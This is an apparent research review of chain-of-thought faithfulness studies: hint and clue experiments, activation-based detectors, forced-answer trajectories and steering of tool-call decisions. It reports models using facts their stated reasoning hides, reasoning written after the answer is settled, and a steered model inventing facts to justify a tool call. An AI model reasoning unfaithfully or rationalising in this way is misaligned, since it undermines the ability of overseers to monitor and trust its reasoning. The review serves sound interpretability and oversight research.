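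The evaluation organisation METR tested a version of this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025). It combined mathematics questions that the models always got wrong without help with 131 kinds of clue to the answer. Some clues gave the answer directly, while others required work, such as finding the length of a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

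In 21,272 responses to clues that the models couldn't use without a chain of thought, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one in most cue experiments. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model that calculates 16 + 7 = 23 passes even if it gives a false source for the numbers. When METR required models to admit using the clue, they didn't do so reliably, even with complex clues. But the looser standard is arguably the right one for learning how a model calculated something. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and that prompt may also have made them more open about using them.

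Bürger and colleagues showed in October 2026 that necessity isn't enough. They gave Qwen3-8B descriptions of patients with thyroid conditions and removed one fact at a time. If the model diagnoses a patient correctly with probability p₁ when the fact is in the prompt and p₀ when it isn't, the fact must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

With p₁ = 50% and p₀ = 40%, for example, R is 20%. The researchers sampled at least 1,000 chains of thought under each condition and kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without one. On average, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a field recording a query about thyroxine treatment influenced at least 24%. The stated reasoning almost never used either fact.

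Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model needed the chain for other work, such as interpreting laboratory values, and considered the patient's sex only at the end. They took chains written without the fact and added it to the question at the point where the model had settled on an answer, keeping the chain fixed. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. The facts therefore seem to have acted mostly by shaping the reasoning, which didn't acknowledge them.

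The researchers suggest that a chain of thought might become reliable once a model has to spend many consecutive steps on what a reader wants to detect. They haven't tested this, but it would fit both their result and METR's, because a patient's sex can shift a diagnosis slightly at many points, while a complicated clue takes several steps to decode.

Long multiplication is more like the clue, at least when the factors are too large for the model to multiply without writing out the steps. Choosing between columns and decomposition may take much less work than the multiplication itself, so even accurate steps could be little evidence of why the model chose its strategy.

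### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from activations

A reader who can't trust the text might look inside the model instead. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) tries this with VERITAS, a system that translates activations into words using an estimate of how each layer's activations affect what the model will write later. The researchers compared faithful and unfaithful chains for the same questions and found words, such as "text", "provided" and "assess", whose directions in the activations were more closely associated with the faithful chains. To judge whether a new chain is faithful, a simple classifier uses how strongly the activations match these words, and how the match changes across layers and from the start of the text to the end.

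Wang and colleagues also expressed the visible text in the same terms. The internal and visible patterns were more similar for faithful chains, especially near the end, but the classifier uses only the internal patterns.

VERITAS had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful chains) of 0.749 across five datasets with activations from Qwen3-4B, and 0.737 with activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The best alternative method scored 0.655 and 0.644, and guessing would score 0.5. On a set of biomedical questions, VERITAS scored only 0.641 and 0.621.

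However, the activations usually didn't come from the model that wrote the chain. Wang and colleagues fed finished chains from several models into Qwen3 and Llama and recorded those two models' activations. These can reveal patterns in the writing, but not the computation that produced it. On the dataset where VERITAS did best, a chain also counted as faithful if it acknowledged the hint, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise acknowledgements. It would be useful to compare it with a classifier trained on the same labels using only the text.

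One of the alternatives was perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Its average balanced accuracy was 0.547 with Qwen3 and 0.508 with Llama, so the likelihood of a chain of thought was almost no help in judging whether it was faithful.

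## Forced answers: a related measurement that can be checked

Researchers can also study which answer a model is likely to give, rather than which strategy it is likely to use. They interrupt the model partway through its reasoning, make it answer immediately, and compare that answer with the one it gives when it finishes reasoning.

### Cutting the reasoning short

The idea comes from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They took chains of thought that a model had already written, cut each one off after every sentence in turn, and asked for the answer each time. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, call the resulting sequence an answer trajectory. For a chain of *n* steps it is

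T = (A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ)

where A₀ is the answer without any reasoning and Aᵢ is the answer after *i* steps. The last switch is

t* = the largest *i* for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁

so the answer is settled from step t* + 1 onwards. If the answer never changes, t* is −1 by convention.

Here is an invented trajectory for 47 × 36:

| i | Step just written | Forced answer Aᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 1,672 |
| 1 | Split 47 into 40 and 7 | 1,672 |
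| 2 | 40 × 36 = 1,440 | 1,692 |
| 3 | 7 × 36 = 252 | 1,682 |
| 4 | 1,440 + 252 = 1,692 | 1,692 |
| 5 | Check: 1,800 − 108 = 1,692 | 1,692 |

The answer changes three times and t* is 3, so the answer is settled from step 4 and only the check comes afterwards. But the correct answer first appears after step 2. *Drop the Act* (2026) treats every step after the correct answer becomes available as performative, which here would include steps 3 and 4. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* avoids this by measuring separately whether the model can give the right answer at some point and whether the answer stays right from then on. Datta and colleagues also smooth their trajectories by counting a new answer only once it has lasted several steps. If a new answer had to last two steps, this trajectory would have a single switch, at step 5.

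### How early answers settle

Lanham and colleagues gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight multiple-choice tests. The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three tests of school-level science, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, applied the method to two much newer reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared three ways to predict a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. The first was a forced answer, and the second was an attention probe, a small classifier that combines activations from all the tokens so far. For the third, a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the reasoning and either named the option the model seemed likely to choose or replied "N/A".

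On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of the MMLU exam questions, forced answers and the probe were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. The table shows the average difference between the rate at which the monitor's accuracy rose and the rate for each of the other two. Zero means the rates were the same.

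| Model and test | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1 therefore seems to have relied on its reasoning to reach an answer much more on the harder test than on the easier one. But this measure doesn't count a constant lead, so it would be zero even if forced answers were 20 points more accurate than the monitor from beginning to end. The monitor also starts at a disadvantage, because it has almost no text to read and is told not to solve the question itself.

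A linear probe, which reads the activations at one token, averaged 31.9% on DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers, close to chance, while the attention probe averaged 88.0%. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the attention probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer stayed at or above 90% throughout. On a question about the term "New World Order", for example, the model went through all four options three times with no change in the probe's confidence. In other responses, the probe's prediction changed along with the text. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, then switched when the model wrote about how Python 3 differs. Expressions of doubt or sudden insight were about half as common per step in the 215 high-confidence responses as in the rest, which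 suggests they aren't just a matter of style.

The kind of task also made a large difference in the experiments by Datta and colleagues. These are their results for Qwen3-4B, before smoothing:

| Task | Answer never changed | Share of reasoning after the last switch |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 41.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 35.7% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 64.7% |
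| Mathematics with numeric answers | 19.4% | 42.6% |

The last column evidently covers only cases where the answer changed, since otherwise the figure for choosing a tool would be close to 100%.

Datta and colleagues emphasise that, averaged over all tasks, the answer changed on only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last switch. But the 32% depends heavily on the mix of tasks. On the numeric problems, the closest to multiplication, the answer changed about four times out of five. Skipping the reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 60.3 points on these problems, compared with 14.6 on the multiple-choice questions.

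Even on numeric problems, much of the reasoning came after the answer had settled. Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether the current forced answer matched the final one. At one setting, stopping when the probe was confident enough cut reasoning tokens by 41% and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that answers often settle in a single step, and that stopping there could shorten the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

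Researchers can also look for early commitment without interrupting the model. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability of the correct answer from activations in the middle of the network and checked whether the text had already stated that answer. Across nine models and seven tests, the estimate and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement varied more between tests than between models, and was as low as 4.4% for one model on a planning test. When Li and colleagues replaced steps after the estimate had stabilised, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the final answer didn't depend on much of that text.

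### Forecasts with and without reasoning

Forecasting is a harder test of the method because the answers are open-ended. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, gave a 32B forecasting model questions about future events along with relevant news articles. They had it answer ten times after reasoning freely and ten times with an empty reasoning section.

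The forced answer matched the most common free answer on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two question sets unlike the training data. The model's stated confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90 on the main test). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points on that test. When the forced answer was wrong, the model settled on the correct answer after reasoning 4% of the time and on the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

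The 67% may understate how much the model had settled in advance, because free answers vary too. A useful baseline would be how often two separate batches of ten free answers have the same most common answer. Much of the task may also consist of picking an answer out of the prompt, which needs little written reasoning and would help explain the result. A smaller model from the same family was right at least 86% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and at most 33% of the time when they didn't.

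### Decisions before the first reasoning token

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for signs that a model makes a decision before it starts reasoning. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B requests along with descriptions of software tools, such as a weather service, and recorded whether each model called a tool. They trained linear probes to predict this from the activations just before the first reasoning token.

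The probes for both models scored above 0.90 on two sets of requests, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and request set. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen case with a tool call above one without, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe's prediction before the reasoning agreed with its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

However, a probe could score well without detecting a decision. The activations presumably show how well each tool fits the request, and that would predict the eventual choice even if the model had not made it yet.

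The researchers therefore also tried to alter the decision. They subtracted the average activations before responses without a tool call from the average before responses with one, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations:

v = μ(tool) − μ(no tool)

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. At the strongest setting, the push reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on its direction, the model and the requests. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

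One user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. The unmodified model replied that it couldn't play the song. The modified model's reasoning said that the user might want the volume tool, and it set the volume to 100. Such rationalisations were common when Qwen3-4B switched to calling a tool on this set of requests. The two language models that judged the responses agreed on how the reasoning had changed in 58 of these cases, and in 53 of the 58 the new reasoning included invented facts or intentions to support the call.

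This is good evidence that the vector affects the decision, but weaker evidence that the model had decided before it began to reason. The researchers added the vector both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote, so the vector could have changed the decision by changing the reasoning. Adding it only before the first reasoning token would be a better test of whether the model decides early.

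Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) faced the same problem in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, because they too modified the activations throughout the response. They report cases where the modified model wrote correct premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them, which suggests that the effect sometimes bypassed the reasoning. Their probes predicted answers least well on logical deduction, with scores of 0.69 to 0.88, while most scores on the other three tasks were above 0.9. Reasoning also improved accuracy most on logical deduction, which fits the pattern in the forced-answer studies.

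### Why answers are easier to force than strategies

Forcing an answer, forcing the opening of a solution and scoring a strategy description all involve text that the experimenter supplies, but they differ in what the model has to predict next. Boppana and colleagues ended DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and supplied the beginning of a formatted answer, so that the natural next token was A, B, C or D. They chose the wording that most often led immediately to one of these letters.

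Each option is a single token, so the researchers don't have to adjust for length. Using four letters as the options also mostly avoids splitting probability between different wordings of the same answer, a problem that affects strategy descriptions. A forced answer is also an example of the behaviour under study rather than a description of it.

Forced answers can be checked mainly because the model eventually answers the same question on its own. Researchers can calculate how often the answer forced at each point in the reasoning matches this final answer, and a low match rate at the end would reveal a problem with the method. Comparing two answer letters is easy, but the same check on strategy scores would require classifying the solutions the model writes freely.

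### Different routes to the same answer

A forced answer doesn't show how the model reached it. In the invented trajectory, the model could give 1,692 after writing only "40 × 36 = 1,440". It might have continued the decomposition internally by working out 7 × 36 and adding it, but it might also have rounded 47 to 50 and corrected for the difference, or recalled the product. A wrong answer can be slightly more informative. An answer of 1,800, for instance, might suggest that the model rounded without correcting.

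*Drop the Act* distinguishes three kinds of faithfulness. Forced answers measure the temporal kind: whether a model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable. They don't measure whether the written premises imply the answer or whether the written steps caused it. In the hint experiments, researchers at least know one cause of the answer because they put the hint in the prompt.

If a model's answer never changes, the model didn't need the reasoning, but it may still have used it. Lanham and colleagues also tested addition. In one solution to 264 + 964, the model added 900 to get 1,164, then 64 to get 1,228. Answers with and without reasoning matched more often for larger models and, among models of the same size, for easier sums. Lanham and colleagues interpret this as more post-hoc reasoning, which a model produces after its conclusion is already certain. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness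 as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) suggests that the measure may be confounded, because larger models can store the knowledge that a chain of thought contains in their weights. But even a model that can add 264 and 964 directly may still use the 1,164 it wrote, and only editing that number would reveal this.

### When the interruption changes the answer

The interruption can also affect the result. When Boppana and colleagues tested smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, forced answers from the 14B and 32B versions became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, even though the models were nearing their final answer. They suggest that the model may draw too heavily on whatever it was working on when interrupted.

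*VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, measures this effect most clearly. The researchers forced an answer after every paragraph and considered it settled once four answers in a row agreed, typically after about 540 tokens. Returning that settled answer gave 39.5% accuracy. Ending the reasoning at the same point and letting the model write its answer freely gave 49.4%, and letting it continue reasoning gave about 53%. A forced answer can therefore stay the same for several steps and still differ from the model's eventual answer. The two ways of ending the reasoning also differed in accuracy by almost ten points, even though the preceding text was identical.

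Part of that difference may come from extra reasoning in the answer. *OS-Pruner* (2026), which studies how to shorten chains of thought, found that two 7B models continued to reason in the answer section if their reasoning ended very early, while GPT-OSS-20B gave only a final answer. The Olmo-3 study excludes replies that resume calculating, which keeps the remaining answers comparable. But the model probably often had no answer ready in the excluded cases, so this method may make answers seem available earlier than they are.
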